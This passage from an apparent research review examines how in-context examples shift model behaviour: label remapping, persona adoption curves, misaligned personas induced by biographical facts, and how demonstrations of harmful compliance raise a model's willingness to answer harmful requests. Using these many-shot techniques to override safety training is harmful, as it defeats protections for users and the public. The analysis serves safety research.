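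The mechanism shows its limits in base-8 addition, where Gemma-2 learned a rough tendency to shift digits but not when to apply it. For example, 13+35 is 50 in base 8 but 48 in base 10, so both digits need to change. On sums of this kind, the model changed both digits only 16% of the time and left the base-10 answer unchanged 68% of the time. It also altered the answers to 7% of sums that have the same answer in both bases.

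The heads found in the first search recover about 78% of the off-by-one effect, so some of the mechanism is missing. Ye and colleagues found similar groups in three other models, although in Llama 2 the combined effect was closer to adding two, and that model's accuracy on single digits was only 6%. All the tasks involve a shift, so other operations may work differently. In Llama 2, the function-induction heads were in layers 29 to 31 and didn't overlap with the function-vector heads found by Todd and colleagues, which were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that function-induction heads are a kind of function-vector head that acts only when a task needs a late second step.

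### An answer first, then a label

Ye and colleagues describe both sets of results with one formula, z = f(g(x)), where g is the familiar task, such as classifying a story or adding two numbers, and f is the change the examples make to its result. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes a similar division for classification, in which an inference function works out the answer and a verbalization function maps it to the labels in use.

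The researchers tested this by copying activations from one run into another. In the first run, the examples used the labels "true" and "false", and the model answered "true". In the second, the examples used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The model received a different test question and answered "dog". The researchers then copied the activations at the last token of the first run into the same layer of the second. If those activations carried an answer that did not yet have a label, the second run should produce "cat", a word neither run had produced on its own.

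In Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer. Copying at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". Copying at layers 18 to 20 changed the output to "cat", with a success rate of at least 70% for nearly all the label pairs. Copying at later layers increasingly produced "true", which suggests the answer already had its label by then. Tao and colleagues found the same general pattern in three other models, with up to 70 billion weights, and on five datasets covering inference between sentences, film reviews and news topics.

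The copied activations might have carried only the text of the test question, leaving the second run to solve it again. To check this, the researchers had the source run perform a different task, such as detecting negation, on the same kind of sentence pairs. The second run had no examples of that task, yet it gave the source run's answer more often than chance in all but one setting. The success rates varied more than in the main experiment, so this evidence is weaker.

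Their label sets replaced the ordinary labels with other words, such as "cat" and "dog", rather than swapping them. Applying the account to false labels is therefore a small further step. If the model can map an inferred "true" to "cat", it can plausibly map it to "false" in the same way. This would also explain why the middle layers gave better answers than the last layer in the 2023 experiments.

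### Would the errors spread?

A liar also knows the right answer, so finding it inside the network does not by itself favour a task over a norm such as "be dishonest here". The stronger evidence for a task is that the model misses every sum by exactly one, which a dishonest speaker has no reason to do, and that other tasks reuse the same heads. One of those tasks is a Caesar cipher, where the shifted letter is the correct answer, so heads that encoded dishonesty would have no obvious use in it.

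However, the off-by-one design makes a norm hard to infer. If an unreliable speaker picks at random from ten nearby wrong answers, each off-by-one sum is ten times as likely under the add-one rule as it is from that speaker. After four examples, the likelihood ratio is 10,000 to 1 in favour of the rule. A norm would be easier to infer from errors that follow no rule, such as 1+1=5 and 2+2=3.

The norm reading also predicts mistakes on unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. None of the three main studies tested for this. Halawi and colleagues took the examples and the test inputs from the same dataset, and the other two studies asked only questions of the same kind as the examples.

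*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers in conversations with more recent assistants, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance dropped by 38% in maths and 40% in coding when the user had suggested a wrong answer or the assistant had given one earlier. But the wrong answer was to the same question the model then had to solve, so the result doesn't show that errors spread from one question to another.

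Training on wrong answers can have much broader effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but incorrect answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and measured the share of misaligned answers. For maths, that share rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The trained model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned higher probability to the true ones.

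In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of 12 recent news facts in two ways. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the false fact, and others came from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This fits the idea that the model learns something about the speaker when an answer contradicts its earlier training, and learns less when the falsehood is more plausible.

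These effects came from training, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that demonstrations of false beliefs can also make a Gemini model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

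## How evidence for a persona builds up with more examples

The table of odds near the start uses the same factor for every example, but each further example has less effect on a real model, so the table can't be used to predict when a model will switch. Bigelow and colleagues measured how a model adopts a persona as examples accumulate and fitted a formula that accounts for this diminishing effect.

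### Yes-or-no answers in character

Each test item asks the model whether a statement is something it would say, to be answered "Yes" or "No". In one statement, the speaker will do anything to get what they want. There are 1,000 statements for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Post-trained models rarely answer as these personas would, but they can learn to do so from examples, so an experimenter can observe the shift from start to finish.

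Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, followed by a new statement. The researchers used 25 prompt lengths, with 100 random selections of examples for each, and recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer. Their main models were the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. As examples were added, the probability rose slowly at first, then steeply, and levelled off close to 100%.

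The persona's answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A model that repeated the last answer, or always answered "Yes", would match the persona only half the time. Neither strategy can explain the near-perfect scores, although copying the answer to the most similar earlier statement might partly explain them.

### The law, term by term

The law concerns the model's odds for the persona against everything else, o = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the persona. Taking the natural logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each influence on the odds becomes a separate term.

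The first term, b, is the prior log odds, with no examples or steering. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.

The second term is the evidence from N examples. Bigelow and colleagues start by assuming that each example matches the persona, which leaves the persona's log-likelihood unchanged, and contradicts the alternative, which lowers the alternative's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. On this assumption alone, the evidence would be proportional to N. They multiply it by a discount, N^(−α), because earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve with prompt length according to a power law, with each example adding less than the one before. The evidence is then γN^(1−α), where γ sets its strength and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. If α is 0, every example counts equally.

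The third term is steering. The researchers built a vector from the usual difference of averages, here between answers that fit the persona and answers that don't, and added m times that vector. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, this should raise the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The full law is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona overtakes the alternative when the log odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

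N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

As a made-up example, suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. Without steering, the crossover comes at 4² = 16 examples. A steering term of +2 halves the deficit the examples have to overcome, so the crossover comes at 2² = 4 examples.

| Examples | Evidence, √N | Probability of the persona, no steering | Probability of the persona, steering term +2 |
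| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 6 | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 8 | 98% | 99.8% |

The first example adds 1 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.13, so a quarter of the examples is enough to make up half the deficit. Steering away from the persona increases the number of examples needed, and a steering term of −2 moves the crossover from 16 to 36. Near the crossover, a modest change in steering produces a large change in behaviour. With 16 examples in the prompt, the probability of the persona is 12% at a steering term of −2, 50% at zero and 88% at +2.

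The fit can't establish whether steering raises the prior, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, or adds a fixed amount of evidence, because the terms are added together and either change would have the same effect. The additive form does rule out some other explanations. If steering made the model weigh each example more heavily, for instance, its effect on the log odds would grow with the number of examples.

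### How well the law fits

The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, using average probabilities at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the fit, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

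| Model | Correlation, all held-out probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The law also fitted Llama-3.1-70B (correlation 0.98), which began to answer in character after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for harmless traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science.

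These tests are better evidence about steering than about examples, because the held-out data had new steering strengths but the same prompt lengths as the data used for fitting. The correlation of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that someone could run ten examples and predict what happens at a hundred. That prediction would be more useful for safety, since developers want to know in advance how long a prompt has to be before a model's behaviour changes.

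The law also describes averages, and single prompts can behave differently. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved about a third of individual samples in the wrong direction. Some of this variation has nothing to do with the trait. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that on yes-or-no persona questions, a steering vector can work better when the desired answer is "Yes" than when it is "No", or the reverse. Bigelow and colleagues balanced "Yes" and "No" answers, which keeps this from biasing the average much but doesn't remove the variation.

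The law no longer holds beyond a certain steering strength, where the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may not represent the persona as a single direction, or that their method of building the vector failed to find that direction.

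### The same curve for swapped labels

Bigelow and colleagues ran the same experiment on a task without a persona, in which the model labeled the sentiment of sentences from financial news and the examples rotated the meanings of the three labels. The law predicted the probability of the rotated label with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. Steering also worked, using a vector built from the difference between rotated and ordinary labels.

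So an S-shaped curve doesn't show whether a model is inferring a norm or a task. The derivation assumes only that there are two competing hypotheses, that the examples consistently favour one of them, and that later examples count for less. These conditions can hold for a labelling rule as well as for a character.

The constants b and γ don't separate the two readings either, because none of their possible values is unique to a norm. The rotated labels took substantially more examples than the personas, but that could be due to a lower prior or to weaker evidence from each example.

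The curve doesn't establish that the model updates in a Bayesian way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three others on seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The data included two reasoning benchmarks and yes-or-no questions about three of the same personas. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for a power law, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that a Bayesian account is compatible with the models' behavior, but did not claim to have proved it.

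The Bayesian formula did do better at predicting the rest of a curve from its start. In small transformers trained on artificial text, each formula was fitted to the first 5% of the curve and used to predict the remainder. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best. This test is closer to the forecast a developer would want, though it used much simpler data.

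### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues wanted a formula whose constants have a meaning, so that they could ask which of them post-training alters. Write P₊ for the probability of an example under the behaviour that the prompt demonstrates and P₋ for its probability under the alternative. The priors of the two are ρ₊ and ρ₋. After n examples, the probability of another example like them is

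p = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

This is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the updated odds of the two behaviours. The constant K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. If K is 0.5, two examples count as one.

Training that suppresses a behaviour could lower its prior, or it could lower K, making the behaviour harder to pick up from examples. In the earlier case, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and each example favoured the behaviour by a factor of three. With K at 1, the behaviour becomes more likely than not at the fifth example. Cutting the prior odds tenfold delays this only to the seventh, while halving K delays it to the ninth. To delay it for a hundred examples, training would have to cut the prior odds to about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷ with K still at 1, or reduce K to about 0.04 with the prior odds unchanged.

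The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' law makes a low prior more protective. With the illustrative constants used above, cutting the prior odds tenfold moves the crossover from 16 examples to about 40. Under either formula, though, enough examples will overcome any prior above zero.

To see what training changes, Arora and colleagues first took small transformers that had learned five artificial patterns of text and trained them further on only one. Small amounts of this training shifted the models' prior strongly toward that pattern but left what they had learned about the others mostly intact. Preference optimisation, by contrast, changed what the models had learned about all five patterns, including the one it was meant to favour.

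They then compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. On the three persona datasets, post-training lowered the prior of the unwanted answers, but the fitted weight of the persona still approached 100% as examples accumulated. A lower prior also did not keep the unwanted behaviour from returning in tests with requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. This agrees with an earlier finding by Anil and colleagues (2024) that many examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that training has suppressed.

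In Arora and colleagues' fits, K and P₊ both changed after post-training, although they conclude that post-training changes only the prior. On the persona datasets, K was 58 to 76% lower in the post-trained model, which would make the personas harder to learn. But P₊ rose from between 0.53 and 0.63, barely better than a coin toss between "Yes" and "No", to 0.98 or higher.

These changes have opposite effects on the evidence from one example, which is K × log(P₊/P₋). A model with more definite answers can therefore get more evidence from each example despite a lower K. For instance, if P₋ were 0.4 before post-training and 0.05 after it, the fitted values for Machiavellianism would give each example almost three times as much evidence in the post-trained model. So post-training altered more than the prior in this model, and K alone doesn't show whether the persona became harder to learn. The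 safer conclusion is that post-training made the persona less likely at the start, but a long enough prompt can still produce it.

### Sorting statements or becoming someone

A model could treat the persona datasets as a labelling task. A prompt full of psychopathic answers fits the rule "say Yes to callous statements and No to considerate ones", and the model could apply this rule without changing how it behaves elsewhere. If it has inferred a callous speaker instead, it should also reply more coldly to the bereaved person from the travel example. Bigelow and colleagues tested only further statements about the same trait, for which both explanations predict the same answers.

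A transfer test would put the question about grief after the yes-or-no examples. It needs a control prompt with the same statements and answers, in which each question is whether the statement is callous rather than whether the model would say it. Both prompts demonstrate the same way of sorting statements, but only the first contains evidence about the speaker. If the reply to the bereaved person is cold after the first prompt but not after the second, the model has inferred more than a sorting rule.

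The law also predicts what the transfer looks like. Suppose the sorting rule and the callous persona explain the examples equally well, and the rule starts out three times as probable. The examples raise both together, so the persona's share of their combined weight stays at a quarter. As examples are added, coldness should then reach about half its final level at the same N* as the yes-or-no curve, but level off at a quarter of the full effect. That plateau would measure how much weight the model gives to the persona relative to the task. If the coldness appeared at a quite different number of examples, the two effects would probably have different causes.

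The closest existing result favours the persona reading. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* prompted models with nonsensical, innocuous questions and binary answers. The questions were the same for every persona, and only the answers differed. Models inferred information about the persona from these answers and acted on it in semantically unrelated safety questions. A narrow task reading doesn't predict this, because a rule for answering nonsense questions gives no guidance about safety.

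The transfer might still be weaker in free text than in a choice between two words. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.3-70B along directions for broad personality traits such as extraversion. Steering reliably changed which statements the model chose from a list as fitting its persona, but had limited influence on open-ended answers. A crossover point measured with yes-or-no questions may therefore come well before any change a user would notice in conversation.

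### Biographical facts

Another test of transfer uses biographical examples. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B questions and answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music. They then asked the model who it was and, separately, five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers to the unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment.

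The share of answers that identified the speaker as Hitler followed the law of Bigelow and colleagues and passed 50% at about six facts. The alignment score fell at about the same point, from roughly 92 to 53, as one would expect if a single inferred character explained both changes. Mixing ordinary assistant answers in with the facts slowed the change, as contrary evidence should. On a wider set of 38 questions the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions give little opportunity to express a dictator's views.

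The effect depended on the examples pointing to a particular person. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had produced odd personas when other researchers trained models on them, but putting up to 90 such examples in a prompt produced essentially no shift. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model needs a coherent character to switch to, one that is well represented in its training text. In terms of the law, the examples can only have an effect if they support a concept whose prior is high enough.

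Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. Persona adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misaligned answers, but when given harmful ones, they voiced the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The change in behaviour therefore depends on whom the facts describe, which rules out the explanation that a long list of odd personal facts simply disrupts a model's usual behaviour.

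### Playing a part as a task

Task inference could still explain why examples affect answers to unrelated questions. The model may have inferred that the user wants it to play a character, and playing a character affects answers on every subject. A commenter reported that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes remarked on the pattern in the facts and tried to work out whom they described, and Berczi and colleagues said they had seen the same thing. They described personas induced by examples as largely role-play, though they think the model still takes on the character's behaviour.

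Under task inference, the model infers a broad task, "answer as this person would", and this account predicts most of what norm inference predicts. The predictions differ when the user asks the model to drop the persona. A model that is playing a part on request should stop, whereas a model that has inferred how the speaker in this conversation really behaves has less reason to.

The evidence here favours role-play. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim et al., 2026) compared ways of giving a model a persona and scored how firmly the model held the identity and how far its values moved. Models given examples in the prompt readily named themselves as the character but easily dropped it when asked. After 32 examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to answer when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. It gave advice when a written instruction had set up the same character.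 Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the personas from examples. Most of these scores are based on eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions changed some results a great deal.

That GPT-4.1 result also shows why the yes-or-no curve is incomplete evidence of how the model behaves. Asking a model whether it would say something elicits a self-description, which can change while the behaviour stays the same. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared self-descriptions with behaviour in 11 models. On a task measuring sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation. In separate conversations the correlation was −0.07, and giving the models detailed personas raised it only to 0.09, even though the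 personas generally made their self-descriptions more consistent. These personas came from written descriptions, so the result applies only indirectly to personas built from examples.

Role-play may also explain why examples have so little effect on what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B up to 32 biographical answers by historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that detects from the model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. The examples changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's overall results. The character still had some effect, as the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for those the figure would have rejected. Bigelow and colleagues use a model's "belief" in a persona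 to mean the weight it gives to a hypothesis about who is speaking. That weight can approach 100% while the model continues to represent the persona's opinions as false.

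## Do examples teach that "this assistant complies"?

A prompt full of answers to dangerous requests can lead a model to answer the next one. The model may have learned only that requests of this kind get answers, or it may have inferred that the assistant does whatever anyone asks. Harmless examples can separate these explanations. Answering a question about baking is also compliance, so if examples teach a general rule of compliance, harmless ones should also make the model more likely to answer a dangerous request.

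In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested this by mixing benign compliance demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request, with harmful compliance demonstrations, in which it helps with a request it should have refused. They varied the number of each and measured how often models complied with a new harmful request.

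### Three hypotheses about two counts

Write N_b for the number of benign examples, N_h for the number of harmful ones, and P for the probability that the model complies with the harmful request at the end. The hypotheses differ in which counts P depends on:

| Hypothesis | Formula | Effect of adding 24 benign examples to 8 harmful ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total-count | P = f(N_b + N_h) | The same as adding 24 harmful ones |
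| Harmful-count | P = f(N_h) | None |
| Joint-count, with amplification | P = f(N_b, N_h) | Compliance rises |
| Joint-count, with dilution | P = f(N_b, N_h) | Compliance falls |

The total-count hypothesis is the simplest version of "this assistant complies", in which the subject of the request makes no difference. The harmful-count hypothesis holds that harmless examples give a model no new information, because it already helps with harmless requests. Under amplification, harmless examples raise compliance but may have less effect than harmful ones.

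A model that infers norms need not follow the total-count hypothesis. Suppose it is inferring whether the examples come from an assistant that answers everything or one that answers harmless requests but refuses harmful ones. Both would answer the baking question, say, 95% of the time, so that example has a likelihood ratio of one and favours neither. If the permissive assistant answers harmful requests 90% of the time and the careful one 10%, each answered harmful request favours the permissive one by nine to one. An ideal Bayesian with only these two candidates would therefore behave as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts.

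Amplification and dilution each require the model to consider another candidate. Amplification occurs if the model also considers an over-cautious assistant that refuses many harmless requests. Benign examples count against that candidate, so the other two gain weight, including the permissive one, and compliance with harmful requests rises. Dilution could arise if the model considers a kind of conversation devoted to harmful material. A harmless question is unlikely in such a conversation, so it is evidence of a more ordinary one, provided that the model treats questions as well as answers as evidence.

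Plain copying fits the total-count hypothesis best. If a model only copies the absence of refusals in earlier replies, examples about baking should have the same effect as examples of more harmful requests.

### Equal totals, unequal effects

Dai and Patel tested four post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B (the last number in each name is the approximate number of weights in billions). They ran each of 1,404 harmful queries from three benchmarks with two random selections of examples, giving 2,808 responses per condition. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation.

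Another model classified each response as a refusal or not, and the compliance rate is the share of responses that were not refusals. A confused or useless answer therefore counts as compliance.

To test the total-count hypothesis, they held the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and made none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them harmful. If only the total matters, the five compliance rates at a given total should be equal apart from chance. A chi-squared test measures how far they depart from that:

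χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the counts of compliant and refusing responses in each of the five groups, and the expected counts are those that would occur if the rates were equal across groups. Dai and Patel ran six tests per model, so they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

Llama, OLMo and Gemma passed this threshold at every total number of examples, and their compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples. At 64 examples, all three p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁹. These results rule out the total-count hypothesis for these models.

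The test also rejected the hypothesis for GPT-OSS, but much less consistently: it did so at 8, 32, 64 and 128 examples but not at 4 or 16. When Dai and Patel replaced the benign examples with harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, the test did not reject the hypothesis for GPT-OSS at any number of examples. With 2,808 responses in each of the five groups, a steady rise in compliance from 10% to 13% would be enough for rejection, so the test can reject equal rates even when a model's behaviour hardly changes. GPT-OSS's compliance stayed low throughout, which leaves little difference between the two kinds of example to detect.

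### The effect of benign examples

Rejecting the total-count hypothesis doesn't show what benign examples do. At a fixed total, every added harmful example replaces a benign one, so compliance would rise with the harmful share whether benign examples had a weak positive effect, no effect or a negative one. Dai and Patel therefore held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 responses from each model:

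log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

The left-hand side is the log odds of complying. If β₂ is zero, benign examples make no difference, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. A positive β₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution.

The size of β₂ is easiest to read as a factor on the odds. Each doubling of N_b + 1 multiplies the odds of complying by 2 to the power β₂, which for Llama is 0.88. Going from no benign examples to 31 is five doublings and multiplies Llama's odds by 0.54. (This takes the logarithms to be natural ones.)

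| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | p-value | Factor on the odds from 31 benign examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 7 × 10⁻¹²³ | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 | 1.12 |

If harmful examples had brought both models to 50% compliance, 31 benign ones would lower Llama to about 35% and Gemma to about 33%. The total effect is substantial, but the effect per example is small, since each one lowers Llama's odds of complying by an average of only 2%.

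In OLMo, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for β₂ of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, so the data rule out anything more than a small effect. For GPT-OSS, the coefficient would raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%.

These p-values treat the 42,000 responses as independent, although each query recurs with every combination of counts. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which accounting for repeated items more than tripled the standard errors. Here the correction could also shrink them, because each query is compared with itself across conditions. Llama's and Gemma's coefficients would remain significant even if their standard errors tripled. GPT-OSS's would lose significance if its standard error grew by about a third, so its amplification is best treated as unconfirmed.

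Benign examples can strongly dilute the effect of harmful ones. With 16 harmful examples and 48 benign ones, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. When half of the 64 examples were harmful, it complied 7 points more often than with no examples, and when three quarters were harmful, 17 points more often.

### Before and after preference optimisation

OLMo's developers released the model after each stage of post-training, so Dai and Patel could find out when benign examples stopped affecting compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, which means 31 benign examples would multiply the odds of complying by 1.38, raising a 50% chance of complying to about 58%. After preference optimisation, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer differed significantly from zero. It stayed near zero after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

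The difference between +0.092 and −0.011 is about ten standard errors, judging by the reported p-values, so it is significant at any usual threshold. The fine-tuned version is the study's clearest case of harmless help making a model more willing to give harmful help. Dai and Patel did not report the total-count test for this version, so it is unclear whether its benign examples had nearly as much effect as harmful ones or much less.

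If preference optimisation had only lowered a prior, as Arora and colleagues concluded post-training did in Llama, it would mostly have changed β₀, the starting point. The change in β₂ suggests that it altered what a benign example counts as evidence for.

The safety scores don't support the simpler explanation that preference optimisation just taught OLMo to refuse more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores for the 32-billion-weight model of 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference optimisation and 89.5 at the end of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that preference optimisation raised the rate of unsafe answers in the 7-billion version. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on one of the study's two benchmarks, but the finished model still gave more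 unsafe answers on both than the supervised fine-tuned model (3.9% against 3.0%, and 9.8% against 4.8%).

The model did not become less agreeable in general either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave up a correct answer when the user objected to it. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference optimisation. If the larger model changed in the same way, it became more willing to give in to a user, while harmless help stopped making it more willing to answer harmful requests. That fits Dai and Patel's description of refusal becoming separate from general cooperativeness. They leave open whether the two also become separate inside the network.

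The result may depend more on the data than on the method. Preference optimisation trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. For OLMo, a large model wrote many of the preferred responses and a small model wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues swapped the two models' roles in the data that used this pairing, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 0.6% instead of 35%. Different preference data might similarly have left β₂ positive.

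According to Ettinger and colleagues, OLMo's preference stage added 10,000 multi-turn conversations to about 250,000 other pairs. The preferred and rejected versions of each conversation differed only in the last reply, and in half of the conversations the earlier turns were paraphrases of the final question or separate but related questions. These conversations could give a model practice in answering the last question regardless of what came before. They can't have taught OLMo to ignore earlier turns altogether, since harmful examples still raised its compliance. Because the data are public, researchers could repeat the stage without these conversations and see whether benign examples regain their effect.

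### Copying the opening of a reply

If compliance came from copying the surface of earlier replies, a model that copied one feature of them should tend to copy the others. Dai and Patel tested this by giving all the demonstrated replies the same opening, which was neutral in one version and signalled willingness to help in another. They showed the model 64 examples, half of them harmful, and counted how often it used the opening in its replies to harmful queries.

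Llama kept the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals. It also began 51.5% of its refusals with the agreeable opening. Across the mixtures of harmful and benign examples, the share of Llama's replies with the neutral opening stayed between 86% and 92%, while its compliance rate ranged from 10.5 points below the level without examples to 17 points above it. Llama clearly copied the form of the example replies, but how much it copied barely predicts how often it complied.

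Gemma showed the opposite result. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points over the same mixtures, but it used the neutral opening in fewer than 3% of its replies. It must have picked up compliance in some way other than by copying how each reply began. Together, the two models' results are good evidence that format adoption and compliance are separate effects, and that pattern copying does not explain the rise in compliance.

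Dai and Patel go further and suggest that deciding to refuse makes Gemma discard all formatting from the examples. Gemma used the agreeable opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. However, a refusal that starts by agreeing to help contradicts itself, so a model could avoid the opening for that reason alone. The neutral opening would be a fairer test, but Gemma hardly used it even when it complied. OLMo fell between the other two models, with the agreeable opening in 54 to 70% of its compliant replies and 15 to 18% of its refusals.

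The separation is incomplete, because the agreeable opening itself raised compliance in Llama and OLMo and lowered it in Gemma. Wording can therefore also serve as evidence about conduct.

None of this distinguishes learning a narrow task from inferring a norm, because the final query was always harmful. A model that had learned only to "answer requests like these" would respond to harmful examples in the same way as one that had inferred that the assistant is permissive. Evidence for something broader has to come from the benign examples, which affect how the model responds to harmful requests even though they contain none.

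### A reinforced persona or a longer conversation

Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma, benign examples reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. The examples don't mention safety, so the model would already have to associate helpfulness with harmlessness. This is plausible if, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah think, models learn which kinds of behavior tend to occur in the same character. Assistants that answer everyday questions politely mostly also refuse dangerous requests, at least in the conversations used for post-training.

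Later examples have more influence than earlier ones, so benign examples could have weakened the harmful ones simply by separating them from the query. The default design rules out this rival explanation by placing the benign examples first, where adding more of them does not move the harmful ones further from the query.

Adding benign examples makes the conversation longer, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required software tools and padded the prompts with random text. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its initial 80%. Both changes began at much shorter lengths. Dai and Patel limited each example to 2,000 characters, so their longest prompts contained perhaps 64,000 tokens, long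 enough for a similar effect.

Prompt length seems to affect models differently, so it might explain why dilution appears in some models and not in others. Dai and Patel argue against this explanation because their results held when the benign examples matched the harmful ones in style and length. But they report that control for the tests with a fixed total, where all the prompts have a similar number of examples. The control shows that the harmfulness of the request matters, rather than its topic or phrasing, but not what happens when benign examples lengthen a prompt with a fixed number of harmful ones, which is where dilution appeared.

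A more direct control would replace the benign examples with the same amount of text that isn't a conversation, such as a chapter of a novel. If compliance fell as far as before, length would be enough to explain the drop. If it fell only after benign conversation, the assistant's behavior in the examples would be the more likely cause.

Dilution could also reflect the shrinking share of harmful examples. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that models given examples of several tasks at once can divide their probability among the tasks' answers. In small transformers trained for the purpose, each answer's probability roughly matched its task's share of the examples, so an even split between two tasks gave each answer about 50%. Larger models such as Llama-3 70B also mixed tasks but strongly favored some of them.

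This is difficult to apply to compliance. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, each task supplied a different answer to the same final question. A benign example supplies no answer to a harmful request, so a larger share of benign examples can lower compliance only if the model links ordinary help with refusing harmful requests. The persona explanation proposes that same link, so tracking shares would be a way for a persona to gain weight and not much of an alternative to the persona explanation.

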